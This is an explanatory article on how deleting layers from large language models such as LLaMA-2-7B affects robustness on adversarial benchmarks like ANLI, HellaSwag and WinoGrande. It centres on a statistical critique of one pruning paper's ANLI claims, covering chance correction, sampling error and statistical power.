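# How removing layers from large language models affects their robustness to adversarial tests and distribution shift

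## What layer pruning removes and how robustness is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass a long list of numbers representing each token through a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. Pruning makes a trained model smaller by deleting parts of it, and depth pruning deletes whole layers. Depth pruning can lower scores on ordinary tests only slightly. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed 10 of the 40 layers of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 55.0 to 52.2. This result does not show whether the drop stays small on inputs that people have written to mislead a model, or on inputs unlike its training data. That is harder to determine, because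 researchers use the word "robustness" for several different things and raw scores from different tests are not directly comparable.

### The layer update

Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward sublayer, which transforms each position on its own. The layer adds its result to the representation that came in. If h(l) is the representation entering layer l, and f_l is everything the layer computes, then

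h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

The running representation h is the residual stream. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) unroll this equation to express the final representation as the embedded input plus the sum of all the layers' updates. These updates are not independent, because each layer computes its own from the total of everything before it. Dropping one layer can therefore change the later updates too, whereas dropping one of many independent terms would hardly matter.

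If an engineer deletes layer l and passes h(l) straight to layer l+1, the network still runs, because every layer takes in and puts out a vector of the same length. At layer l+1, the dense (unpruned) model would compute h(l+1) + f_{l+1}(h(l+1)), but the pruned model computes h(l) + f_{l+1}(h(l)). The update f_l(h(l)) is missing, and layer l+1 computes its own update from a kind of input it did not receive in training. The resulting error affects every later layer. *Ghosted Layers* (Yun, Jo and colleagues, 2026) shows that deleting a block of consecutive layers creates a discrepancy at the cut exactly equal to the sum of the updates those layers would have computed in the dense model.

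According to *Prune&Comp* (2025), every layer increases the magnitude of the hidden state (the contents of the residual stream at that depth), and the largest increase, in the early layers, exceeds 70%. Deleting any layer therefore gives the next one an input that is too small and lacks the deleted layer's contribution. Based on the update equation, Gromov and colleagues expect that a layer is safest to remove where it changes the stream little, and that deleting an early layer should do more harm than deleting a late one because the error passes through more layers.

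Models probably survive layer deletion largely because of the additive residual path. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes earlier work in which image networks with residual connections tolerated the loss of layers, while those without them did not. The paper repeats the experiment on transformers. Only the first layer proved crucial; deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better). In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) hypothesize, by analogy with the image networks, that training over residual paths produces something like an ensemble of shallow sub-networks, none of which is indispensable.

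### Deleting layers and narrowing them

The main alternative is width pruning, which keeps every layer but makes it smaller by removing attention heads (the parallel units of the attention sublayer), feed-forward neurons or hidden dimensions. *Compression Trinity* (2026) lists LLaMA-2-7B as having 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096, 32 attention heads per layer and a feed-forward width of 11,008. In each layer, attention uses four matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or 67 million parameters, and the feed-forward sublayer uses three matrices of 4,096 by 11,008, or 135 million. One layer has about 202 million parameters, and all 32 layers have 6.5 billion. The input and output vocabulary tables bring the total to 6.7 billion.

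*Shortened LLaMA* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of cutting a model of these dimensions by about a third. The table compares the paper's depth-pruned version with the one produced by Wanda-sp, a width-pruning method. The counts per layer can be calculated from the dimensions.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Feed-forward width | Parameters per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
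| Dense | 32 | 32 | 11,008 | 202 million | 6.7 billion |
| Depth-pruned | 21 | 32 | 11,008 | 202 million | 4.5 billion |
| Width-pruned (Wanda-sp) | 32 | 21 | 7,156 | 132 million | 4.5 billion |

Both small models have the same number of parameters, but the depth-pruned one keeps 21 of the 32 layers intact, while the width-pruned one keeps all 32 and makes them smaller. Depth pruning is usually preferred for its speed. When a model serves one request at a time, fetching weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, and Kim and colleagues found that smaller matrices gave little or no speedup in that setting.

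The labels are not always reliable. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lists SliceGPT among its depth-pruning baselines, but SliceGPT replaces each weight matrix with a smaller one and reduces the hidden dimension, which is width pruning by the definitions above.

### Choosing the layers

Most methods run the model on calibration data, a small sample of text, and score each layer. Block Influence, the score that Men and colleagues introduced in ShortGPT, measures how far a layer turns the residual stream:

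BI(l) = 1 − average over tokens of [h(l) · h(l+1)] / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+1)‖)

Men and colleagues score each layer as one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, then delete the lowest-scoring layers in one step. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so a layer that barely changes the residual stream's direction scores near zero. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a layer that doubled the stream without changing its direction would also score zero, even though removing it would halve the next layer's input. Gromov and colleagues use a related measure, the angle between the input and output of n consecutive layers, and delete the n layers with the smallest angle.

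Another approach is to delete a layer and see what happens. Kim and colleagues, in *Shortened LLaMA*, remove each layer in turn, measure the perplexity of what remains, and delete the layers whose absence costs least:

PPL(l) = exp( −average over tokens of log p(token | preceding tokens, layer l absent) )

This measures the effect on the model's output, whereas Block Influence measures only the change at one point in the stack. But it still tests each layer with all the others in place, and two layers may each be dispensable only while the other remains. In *SLEB*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2024) saw this in OPT-6.7B, another open model. Scoring each layer once led them to remove layers 3 to 8 and 10, which are nearly consecutive, and perplexity rose sharply. They therefore use a greedy procedure that deletes the least important layer, rescores the remaining layers in the shortened model,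 and repeats. It chose, in order, layers 6, 7, 3, 24, 18, 30 and 11, and perplexity rose far less. The greedy procedure takes more computing time, since seven deletions from a 32-layer model require 203 trial evaluations instead of 32.

Greedy search can still miss the best combination of layers to remove. In an example from Ding and colleagues, deleting layer 27 or layer 10 alone gave the lowest perplexities, 14.98 and 14.99. Removing both gave 15.45, and re-scoring after the first deletion led to the same pair. Removing layers 10 and 11 gave 15.43. The difference is tiny, but this failure is why they estimate each layer's Shapley value, its average contribution over many subsets of layers.

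No single criterion for choosing which layers to remove works best on every model. In *SHIFT-LLM*, Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from four models under six criteria, without repair, and averaged accuracy over seven tests. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the perplexity criterion did best, at 61.2% against 57.2% for Block Influence (the unpruned model scored 71.0%). On Qwen1.5-7B, it did worst, at 35.9% against 52.1% for Block Influence. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that the calibration setup influenced which layers were removed far more than the search algorithm did, but that the two contributed about equally to the variation in reasoning accuracy.

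Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues (2024) found in *A Deeper Look at Depth Pruning of LLMs* that pruning criteria that take account of the other layers can improve one task while harming another. This may be the important result for robustness. A layer that seems redundant on ordinary calibration text may not be redundant on a different kind of input, and nearly all the criteria in use are calculated only from ordinary text.

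### Recovery training

After deleting layers, many researchers train the shortened model further to repair the damage, which Gromov and colleagues call "healing". One method that needs relatively little compute is LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Continued pretraining takes more compute because it updates every weight on a large corpus. A third option is distillation, which trains the pruned model to reproduce the original model's outputs. The choice of method matters most after severe pruning. *Shortened LLaMA* cut Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from LLaMA, from 6.7 to 2.7 billion parameters. The pruned model averaged 40.1% accuracy on seven commonsense tests after LoRA and 55.0% after continued pretraining, compared with 65.9% for the original model.

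Some repairs need no conventional training. Yun and colleagues used least squares on calibration data to fit a single matrix that estimates the deleted layers' updates from the representation at the cut. With 7 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B deleted, this raised average accuracy on nine tests from 42.6% to 60.0%, compared with 67.8% for the unpruned model. The experiment cannot show whether most of the initial loss came from feeding the later layers unsuitable inputs, with little knowledge lost, because the matrix also does part of the deleted layers' work in a crude linear form.

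Recovery training complicates any comparison of robustness because the final score reflects both the layer removal and the extra training. The training also exposes the model to new text, which may help more on some tests than on others.

### Three meanings of robustness

In much of the pruning literature, "robustness" means how well a model tolerates losing layers. Lad and colleagues use the word this way when they report that models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy after layers were deleted or swapped. Gromov and colleagues also use it this way. They found that Llama-2 models held their MMLU scores until roughly half the layers were gone, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. Neither result concerns difficult or unfamiliar inputs. Lad and colleagues chose test text similar to the models' training data to prevent changes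 of domain from affecting the measurement.

Adversarial robustness is a model's accuracy on inputs designed to cause errors. Some inputs are designed against the model being tested, as when an attacker swaps words in a sentence until that model changes its answer. Others were designed against an older model and kept as a fixed test for all models. Fixed tests take less work to run and make models easier to compare, but they are built around the older model's weaknesses, which a pruned LLaMA may not share.

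Robustness under distribution shift means accuracy on inputs that differ from those the model was trained or adapted on, but that were not designed to fool it. For example, a classifier tuned on film reviews faces this kind of shift when it is applied to reviews of kitchen equipment. Bahri and colleagues use "distribution shift" differently, to mean the change that pruning causes in the network's hidden states, which occurs even on familiar text.

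These meanings are easy to confuse. Ding and colleagues tested their pruned models on a single adversarial benchmark and concluded that their method had potential where users need "resilience to distribution shifts and adversarial perturbations". But the benchmark contains no perturbations in the usual sense of small edits to existing items, and only one of its three parts draws on a wide range of text.

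### The construction of ANLI

That benchmark is Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI), which Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) describe in *Adversarial NLI*. In natural language inference, a model receives a passage (the context) and a statement (the hypothesis) and must decide whether the context entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In one ANLI example, the context describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, and the hypothesis is that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The correct label is contradiction, but the model under attack chose entailment.

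To create each item, a crowd worker received a context and a target label and wrote a hypothesis that fit the label but was meant to fool a model. The worker immediately saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. When the model chose the wrong label, two other people checked the worker's label, and a third broke any tie. The development and test sets contain only model errors that passed this check. Nie and colleagues then trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and began another round against it.

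| Round | Model under attack | Its training data | Contexts | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | BERT-Large | SNLI and MNLI, two earlier inference datasets | Wikipedia | 1,000 |
| R2 | Ensemble of RoBERTa models | The same, plus FEVER (fact-checking claims) and R1 | Wikipedia | 1,000 |
| R3 | Stronger ensemble of RoBERTa models | The same, plus R2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to articles | 1,200 |

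The rounds differ in content as well as difficulty. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) labelled the development items by the reasoning they require and found that numbers were essential to 40.8% of them in R1 and 20.3% in R3. A pruned model that lost some arithmetic ability could therefore lose more accuracy on R1 than on R3 for reasons unrelated to how adversarial the items are. R3 also combines adversarial writing with a change of domain, so a low score there could come from either.

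The test labels are balanced, so a model that always gave the same label would score 33.3%, the chance level. Models can score below chance because the items were selected for being ones that a particular model got wrong. The BERT model scored zero on R1 by design, and the RoBERTa ensembles scored 19.3% on R2 and 20.4% on R3. The test is also hard for models that weren't used to select the items. Williams and colleagues cite the finding that GPT-3, a far larger model, performed not much above chance.

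### Correcting for chance

On multiple-choice tests researchers usually take as the answer whichever option the model finds most probable. This is label scoring, and under it even a ruined model keeps returning labels and scores near chance, well above zero. The portion of the score that pruning can destroy is only the part above chance, and tests differ greatly in how much of that there is. Chance-corrected retention expresses what survives as a share of that part:

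retention = (pruned accuracy − chance) / (dense accuracy − chance)

The robustness gap is retention on an ordinary test minus retention on its adversarial or shifted counterpart. A positive gap means pruning reduced robustness more than ordinary ability.

Take an invented model that loses some layers. The ordinary test offers four options and the adversarial one three.

| Test | Chance | Dense | Pruned | Drop in points | Pruned / dense | Chance-corrected retention |
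|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.0% | 75.0% | 65.0% | 10 | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 33.3% | 45.0% | 39.0% | 6 | 86.7% | 48.6% |

The pruned model kept four fifths of its above-chance performance on the ordinary test but less than half on the adversarial one, a robustness gap of 31 percentage points. This gap doesn't show up in the raw drop in accuracy, which was smaller on the adversarial test, or in the ratio of pruned to dense accuracy, which was the same on both tests.

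Published figures for "performance retention" are often the simple ratio of the pruned model's score to the dense model's. Men and colleagues report that their pruned LLaMA-2-7B retains 86.3% of the dense model's performance, averaged over thirteen tests. On one of these, a Chinese inference test called CMNLI, the dense model scored 32.99% and the pruned model 32.95%, a ratio of 99.9%. But the test has three labels, so guessing would score about 33%, and the dense model had no measurable ability for pruning to preserve.

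The correction becomes unreliable as the dense score approaches chance, because the denominator shrinks and sampling noise has a larger effect. If the invented adversarial test had 1,000 items, like the first two rounds of ANLI, the pruned score of 39% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Dividing by the 11.7 points between the dense model and chance gives a standard error of about 13 points in retention. On CMNLI, the formula gives 112%, which is meaningless because it is the ratio of two differences of less than half a point. The formula fails altogether when the dense score is below chance. For example, the ensemble that scored 20.4% on R3 would gain 13 points of accuracy if damage reduced it to guessing. Retention is informative only when the dense model's margin above chance is large compared with the sampling error.

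## Layer-pruned LLaMA-2 on adversarial language inference

Only one published study appears to have tested layer-pruned large language models on ANLI. The paper, which Ding and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, is mainly about choosing which layers to delete and covers the ANLI test in one paragraph and one figure. Their pruned model scored 36.7% on R1 and 36.6% on R3, the highest of the pruned models they compared, and they concluded that their method "better preserves adversarial reasoning robustness". They based this conclusion on scores only about three percentage points above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

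### Layers as players in a cooperative game

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Ding and colleagues treat each layer as a player. A team S is any subset of the layers that stays in the model, and its winnings u(S) rise as the model's perplexity on calibration data falls. The marginal contribution of layer i is the improvement it brings when it joins a team:

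Δ_i(S) = u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)

The Shapley value of a layer is its average marginal contribution over all possible teams, with equal weight for every team size. For a model with L layers,

φ_i = (1/L) × Σ (k = 0 to L−1) [average of Δ_i(S) over all teams S of k layers that exclude i]

Suppose two layers do the same job and the model needs only one of them. Let u be 1 if at least one is present and 0 if neither is. Deleting either layer alone leaves u at 1, so scoring layers one at a time gives both a score of 0. Each layer's Shapley value is 0.5, the average of the 1 it adds when the other layer is absent and the 0 it adds when the other is present.

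Layers can also interact in the opposite way, as in Ding and colleagues' example of layers 10, 11 and 27. Removing layer 27 alone does slightly less harm than removing layer 11 alone. But once layer 10 is gone, removing layer 27 raises perplexity by 0.46 and removing layer 11 raises it by only 0.44, so layers 10 and 11 are the better pair to delete.

*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) had already used Shapley values to decide how heavily to prune each layer. It limited the computation with a sliding window that accounts only for the influence of neighbouring layers, whereas Ding and colleagues sample combinations of layers from the whole model.

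### Estimating the Shapley values

A model with 32 layers has 2^32 subsets of layers, about 4.3 billion, which is too many to test. Ding and colleagues test a small sample and train a tiny network to predict how the rest would perform.

They first draw 8,000 random masks, each a list of 32 ones and zeros that marks which layers stay. The masks keep 30, 27, 24, 21 or 18 layers, with 1,600 masks of each size. For each mask they run the shortened model on 10 passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and compute a score:

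s(mask) = perplexity of the dense model / perplexity of the shortened model

A mask that doubles the perplexity scores 0.5, and one that leaves it unchanged scores 1. Each passage has at most 128 tokens, so the procedure measures a layer's importance on no more than 1,280 tokens.

They then train the second network, called a surrogate, to predict the score from the mask alone. It has 32 inputs, 64 hidden units and one output, for a total of about 2,200 parameters. On new masks of the same sizes as the training masks, its predictions accounted for about 94% of the variance in the true scores. When three fifths of the test masks kept only 12 to 16 layers, the figure fell to 25%, so the surrogate is reliable only near the sizes it was trained on.

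In the last stage the surrogate scores 80,000 masks. For each layer, it predicts the score of each sampled mask with that layer switched on and with it switched off, and the procedure averages the differences. If the predictions for one mask were 0.56 and 0.50, the difference would be 0.06. The procedure then deletes the layers with the lowest averages. Testing the 8,000 masks took about 15 minutes on one V100, an older data-centre GPU, and the surrogate stage took about 15 more. Ding and colleagues give two estimates of how long the same calculation would take without a surrogate, 320 hours in one place and about 160 in another.

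The averages only approximate Shapley values, which are defined over subsets of every size, because the masks always keep at least 18 layers. This restriction seems to help. A layer's usefulness in a model cut to ten layers is a poor guide to its usefulness in one that will keep 20 or more. When Ding and colleagues added masks that kept only 10 to 16 layers, they made worse choices about which layers to remove. With 12 layers removed from LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity on WikiText-2, a sample of Wikipedia articles, was 38.1 with the original mask sizes and between 48.7 and 74.4 with the smaller sizes mixed in. Masks drawn with no control over size gave 115.6.

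The method still ends by ranking layers with one score each. The scores don't reflect whether a pair, such as layers 10 and 11, can be removed together with little damage, so the method can miss the best combination, just as greedy search can. On LLaMA-2-7B, it did worse than the greedy procedure of Song and colleagues with three layers removed (WikiText-2 perplexity of 14.7 against 14.2), but better with 12 removed (38.1 against 58.1). On LLaMA-3-8B, the greedy procedure did better with 12 layers removed (126.9 against 304.5).

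### The reported ANLI scores

The model in the ANLI test is almost certainly LLaMA-2-7B, though Ding and colleagues do not name it in the brief paragraph describing the test. The sizes they plot, from 6.1 billion parameters (3 layers removed) to 4.3 billion (12 removed), fit both LLaMA-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, which have the same dimensions, but the paragraph follows a table of results for LLaMA-2-7B. The pruned models apparently received no recovery training, which is useful here because the scores would then reflect only the removal of layers.

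One panel of the figure compares pruning methods on the three rounds, and the other shows accuracy with 3 to 12 layers removed. Only the two best values in each group are labeled in the first panel. The text gives two scores, 36.7% on R1 and 36.6% on R3, but not how many layers had been removed from those models. Ding and colleagues write that their method has the highest average over the rounds and "consistently surpasses baselines", but they claim first place only on R1 and R3, so another method presumably did at least as well on R2.

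Neither the text nor the caption includes a score for the dense model, so readers cannot tell whether pruning reduced accuracy on ANLI. For example, a pruned model that scored 36.7% would have lost 13.3 points if the dense model scored 50%, but none if it scored 36%.

*MaskPro* (2025), a paper on another kind of pruning, reports the missing scores for dense LLaMA-2-7B. Tested zero-shot (with no worked examples in the prompt), the model scored 36.4% on R1, 37.2% on R2 and 37.6% on R3. The paper also gives the model's scores after pruning with each of three methods that set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero. This removes half the weights in the affected matrices and keeps all the layers.

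| LLaMA-2-7B | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Dense, from *MaskPro* | 36.4% | 37.2% | 37.6% |
| Layers removed, from Ding and colleagues | 36.7% | – | 36.6% |
| Half the weights removed by SparseGPT | 33.2% | 34.1% | 33.1% |
| Half the weights removed by Pruner-Zero | 33.6% | 33.9% | 33.0% |
| Half the weights removed by MaskPro | 34.4% | 34.1% | 35.7% |

On R1, the layer-pruned model scored higher than the dense one by the equivalent of three items in 1,000. On R3, it scored one point lower, or about 12 items in 1,200. These scores imply a chance-corrected retention of 110% on R1 and 77% on R3, but the two papers may have used different prompts or software settings, which can easily shift a score by a point or more.

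### Sampling error

An ANLI score is a proportion of a limited number of items. If a model answers a share p of n items correctly, and the items are independent, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is 1.5 points for the score of 36.7% on R1's 1,000 items, and 1.4 points for the 36.6% on R3's 1,200 items. The 95% confidence interval on R1 runs from 33.7% to 39.7%. Each score is between two and two and a half standard errors above guessing, which is some evidence that the pruned model can do the task a little. The evidence is stronger when the two rounds are pooled, which puts the score 3.3 standard errors above guessing. The pooled figure probably overstates the evidence somewhat, since the text reports these two rounds as the ones where the method came first.

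The errors are much larger as a share of the dense model's margin over guessing. Dense LLaMA-2-7B scored 3.1 points above guessing on R1, so an error of 1.5 points in the pruned score becomes an error of about 50 percentage points in retention. On R3 it becomes 33 points. Neither figure includes the sampling error in the dense score. The retention values of 110% and 77% are consistent with each other, with no loss, and with a large loss.

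On R1 and R3 combined, the dense model answered 37.0% of 2,200 items correctly and the pruned model 36.6%. The 95% interval for this 0.4-point difference runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.4. The dense model scored only 3.7 points above guessing, so these results are consistent with pruning removing almost nine tenths of that margin or increasing it.

These intervals are probably too narrow because they assume that test items are independent. One crowd worker could write many ANLI items, and a model's answers to items that use the same trick tend to be right or wrong together. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) uses ANLI and three other benchmarks to study how much evaluations depend on assumptions about the distribution of test items.

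Having the top score is also weak evidence when the scores are so close. Suppose Ding and colleagues compared their model with their four depth-pruning baselines, and all five were equally accurate. Each would have a one-in-five chance of leading on any round, and a given model would lead on at least two of the three rounds about 10% of the time. If all five were guessing independently, the highest R1 score would average about 35%.

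A score more than two standard errors above chance may not be significantly higher than the score of a baseline that guesses, because the baseline's score also has sampling error. If a baseline had scored exactly 33.3% on R1, the difference of 3.4 points would have a standard error of 2.1 points, and a standard test would not find it significant. The same is true on R3. Pooled over both rounds, the difference would just pass the usual threshold, but the text gives no baseline scores, so the actual comparison can't be made.

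### The differences ANLI can detect

Researchers planning a comparison can calculate in advance how large a difference it would reveal. The usual standard is a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (the "power") of finding a real one. For two models with accuracy near p, whose scores on n items each are compared as though they came from separate samples, the smallest difference that meets this standard is

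d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

The first number in the bracket comes from the 5% risk, and the second from the 80% power. With p = 0.36 and all 3,200 items from the three rounds, the square root is 1.2 points and d is 3.4 points. For R1 alone, d is 6.0 points.

Over all three rounds, dense LLaMA-2-7B answered 37.1% of the items correctly, 3.8 points above guessing. An unpaired comparison on the full test would therefore reliably detect pruning damage only if pruning removed about 90% of that margin. On R1 alone, even a drop to guessing would usually go undetected.

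In *MaskPro*, for example, the SparseGPT version scored 33.4% pooled over the three rounds, which is the level of guessing. That is 3.7 points below the dense model, or about three standard errors, so the test detected a complete loss of the dense model's margin over guessing. The MaskPro version scored 34.8%, which is 2.3 points below the dense model, or just under two standard errors. It may have lost more than half of the margin, but the unpaired test cannot rule out that it lost nothing, and cannot distinguish the two sparse versions from each other.

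Pairing makes better use of the same items. Both models answer identical questions, and the questions that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test counts only the disagreements. If b is the number of items that only the dense model gets right and c the number that only the pruned model gets right, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

In an invented example with 3,200 items, only the dense model is correct on 360 (b) and only the pruned model is correct on 280 (c). The dense model is therefore 2.5 percentage points more accurate, and z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 80/25.3, or about 3.2. An unpaired test on the same scores gives a z of only 2.1 because it treats the shared difficulty of the questions as noise.

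The gain from pairing depends on how often the models disagree. If exactly one of them is correct on 20% of the items, the smallest detectable difference falls from 3.4 points to 2.2, and at 10% it falls to 1.6. A lightly pruned model probably agrees with its parent on most items, so pairing would help most where the damage is small. It requires no additional model runs, only a saved record of each model's answers. But ANLI would still be too small to detect very small effects. Detecting a one-point difference at 20% disagreement would take about 15,700 items, nearly five times as many as the test contains.

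### Label preferences

Besides statistical power, another difficulty with scores this low is that a model can favour one answer whatever the passage contains. *More Samples or More Prompts?* (2023) tested Llama 2 on ANLI with three different instructions and found that the model chose "neutral" far too often under all three, although the correct labels were evenly spread. The paper therefore left Llama 2 out of its main experiments, and suggested that the model might have been overfitted to inference tasks with the same labels.

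A strong preference of this kind limits accuracy regardless of how well a model understands the text. If a model answers "neutral" on 80% of the items, its accuracy can be at most 53%, because only a third of the items are neutral and it gives another answer on only 20%. Removing layers may weaken or strengthen the preference, so accuracy could rise or fall by a few points without any change in how well the model understands the passages. Accuracy for each label, or a count of how often each model gives each answer, would reveal this, but Ding and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

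Older results show how little one can learn about models of this type from zero-shot ANLI scores. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, tested eight versions of the model on R1, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Their zero-shot accuracy ranged from 32.3% to 34.6%, no wider than one would expect if all eight were guessing. If the test cannot distinguish between models that differ in size by a factor of 1,400, a similar score before and after removing a few layers is poor evidence that nothing was lost.

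### Repeated runs and an ordinary inference test

Label scoring involves no randomness, so testing the same pruned model again would give the same score. The choice of layers, however, depends on randomly sampled masks and calibration passages. Ding and colleagues used one fixed random seed, so their ANLI scores come from a single draw of masks and passages.

Their checks on the method suggest that another draw could produce a noticeably different model. They varied the number of masks, removed 12 layers, and measured perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text.

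| Masks tested | Perplexity on Penn Treebank |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 112 |
| 5,000 | 230 |
| 8,000 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 127 |
| 15,000 | 127 |

Ding and colleagues write that 15,000 masks consistently gave better results than 3,000 at this depth. That is true on WikiText-2, but 3,000 did better on the Penn Treebank and on C4 (web text). There is no steady trend, and much of the variation looks like chance. Using 100 calibration passages instead of 10 gave a perplexity of 269. The setting used for the main experiments, with 8,000 masks and 10 passages, had the lowest Penn Treebank perplexity at 12 layers of any variant tried. The variants differed much less when fewer layers were removed. Pruning with five or ten seeds and testing each resulting model on ANLI would show whether the method's lead is larger than the variation between its own runs.

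The robustness claim also needs to be compared with results on an ordinary test. Ding and colleagues attribute the ANLI result to their method's handling of dependencies between layers. A simpler explanation is that the method damages the model less in general. It had the best average on the paper's ordinary tests at three of the four pruning levels, and a model that keeps more of its general ability would be expected to do better on adversarial items too. The ANLI scores alone cannot show whether the result comes from this or from a benefit specific to robustness.

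MNLI would be a natural control because it has the same three labels as ANLI and its writers were not trying to fool a model. It is one of the two older inference datasets used to train the first model that ANLI's writers attacked. Scores on both tests before and after pruning would give the robustness gap, and a smaller gap after pruning would support a claim that the pruning method protects robustness.

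However, adding MNLI to the existing experiment might not be enough. *Lost in Inference* (2024) cites earlier work in which the first generation of Llama models scored poorly on both MNLI and ANLI. If LLaMA-2-7B also scores near chance on MNLI zero-shot, the control would have the same weakness as ANLI.

### Dense models with a larger margin

The most useful change would be to start from a model that is good at ANLI. The smallest detectable drop is between 3 and 4 points for almost any accuracy, so how much a drop of that size matters depends on how far the dense model scores above chance. One example is FLAN, the 137-billion-parameter model from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which was trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. Averaged over several prompt templates, it scored 47.7% on R1, 43.9% on R2 and 47.0% on R3. The table applies the unpaired formula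 to all 3,200 items.

| Dense model | Accuracy, all rounds | Points above guessing | Smallest detectable drop | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 37.1% | 3.8 | 3.4 points | 90% |
| FLAN | 46.3% | 12.9 | 3.5 points | 27% |
| Invented model | 70.0% | 36.7 | 3.2 points | 9% |

With a starting score like FLAN's, an experiment could detect the loss of about a quarter of the model's ability, and a paired test could detect a smaller loss. FLAN averaged 51.1% zero-shot on MNLI, so its score there also had room to fall. But the MNLI scores varied by about 6 points between prompt templates, compared with 1.4 points on R1. A fair comparison would have to give the dense and pruned models the same prompts, preferably several.

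FLAN is old and Google did not release it, so researchers would need an open model with a similar margin. Developers rarely publish the scores that would help researchers choose one. According to *Lost in Inference*, no paper introducing a new large language model had evaluated its model on an inference benchmark since GPT-3's low ANLI scores in 2020. The same study tested six models on five inference benchmarks and found that the scores separated models by size and quality. Models of every size needed at least one worked example in the prompt to reach reasonable accuracy, so the zero-shot setting may partly explain why LLaMA-2-7B scores so low.

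A researcher repeating the ANLI experiment would therefore do best to test several recent open models with worked examples first, then prune one that scores well above chance on both ANLI and MNLI. The researcher would also need to check whether the model was trained on ANLI's public training set. If it was, the kinds of traps in the test items would no longer be unfamiliar to it, so its score would be a weaker measure of robustness, though it would still show whether pruning damages a learned skill.

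## Layer-pruned models on tests filtered to defeat shortcuts

LLaMA-2-7B scores barely above chance on ANLI, so pruning can't lower its score there by much. The model does much better on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, which are among Ding and colleagues' zero-shot results, and on WinoGrande, which other pruning studies report. All three tests are adversarial in the limited sense that their builders ran models or simple algorithms over a pool of material and kept what those got wrong, a practice known as adversarial filtering. If pruning makes a model rely more on shortcuts such as word association, its scores should fall further on these tests than on unfiltered ones.

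### How the filters work

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced adversarial filtering in *SWAG*, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a video caption from four options. BERT soon scored 86.7% on it. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings. A language model had written the false endings, and BERT had evidently learned to recognize their style.

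HellaSwag uses better false endings and a stronger filter. GPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote many candidate endings for video captions and how-to articles. The filter repeatedly split the data at random, trained BERT-Large on one part to pick out the real endings, and replaced the false endings in the other part that BERT-Large easily rejected. People then removed false endings that sounded realistic. Even after training on HellaSwag, BERT-Large scored 47.3% on the finished test, compared with 25% for guessing and 95.6% for people.

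WinoGrande imitates the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC273), a set of 273 problems that experts wrote by hand. In one of them, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the reader must decide what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, had crowd workers write about 53,000 usable questions of this kind, then filtered them as follows:

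1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 6,000 questions, discard those, and use the model to turn each remaining question into a vector.
2. Train 64 linear classifiers, each on 10,000 randomly chosen vectors, and have each one predict the answers to the rest.
3. Score each question by the share of these predictions that were right, and delete up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, provided they score at least 0.75.
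4. Repeat until a pass deletes fewer than 500.

Filtering left 12,282 questions. In one deleted pair, a monkey played with the balls and ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can solve both by matching the positive word to the objects the monkey played with and the negative word to the ones he ignored. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) argues that the filter often deleted only one question of a pair, and that many of the remaining questions are not true Winograd schemas.

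Nobody wrote the ARC questions to fool a machine. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected 7,787 science questions from school exams and ran two simple solvers on them. One searched a large body of web text for each question together with each answer option, and chose the option with the best-matching sentence. The other chose the option whose phrases were most strongly associated with those of the question, using pointwise mutual information:

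PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

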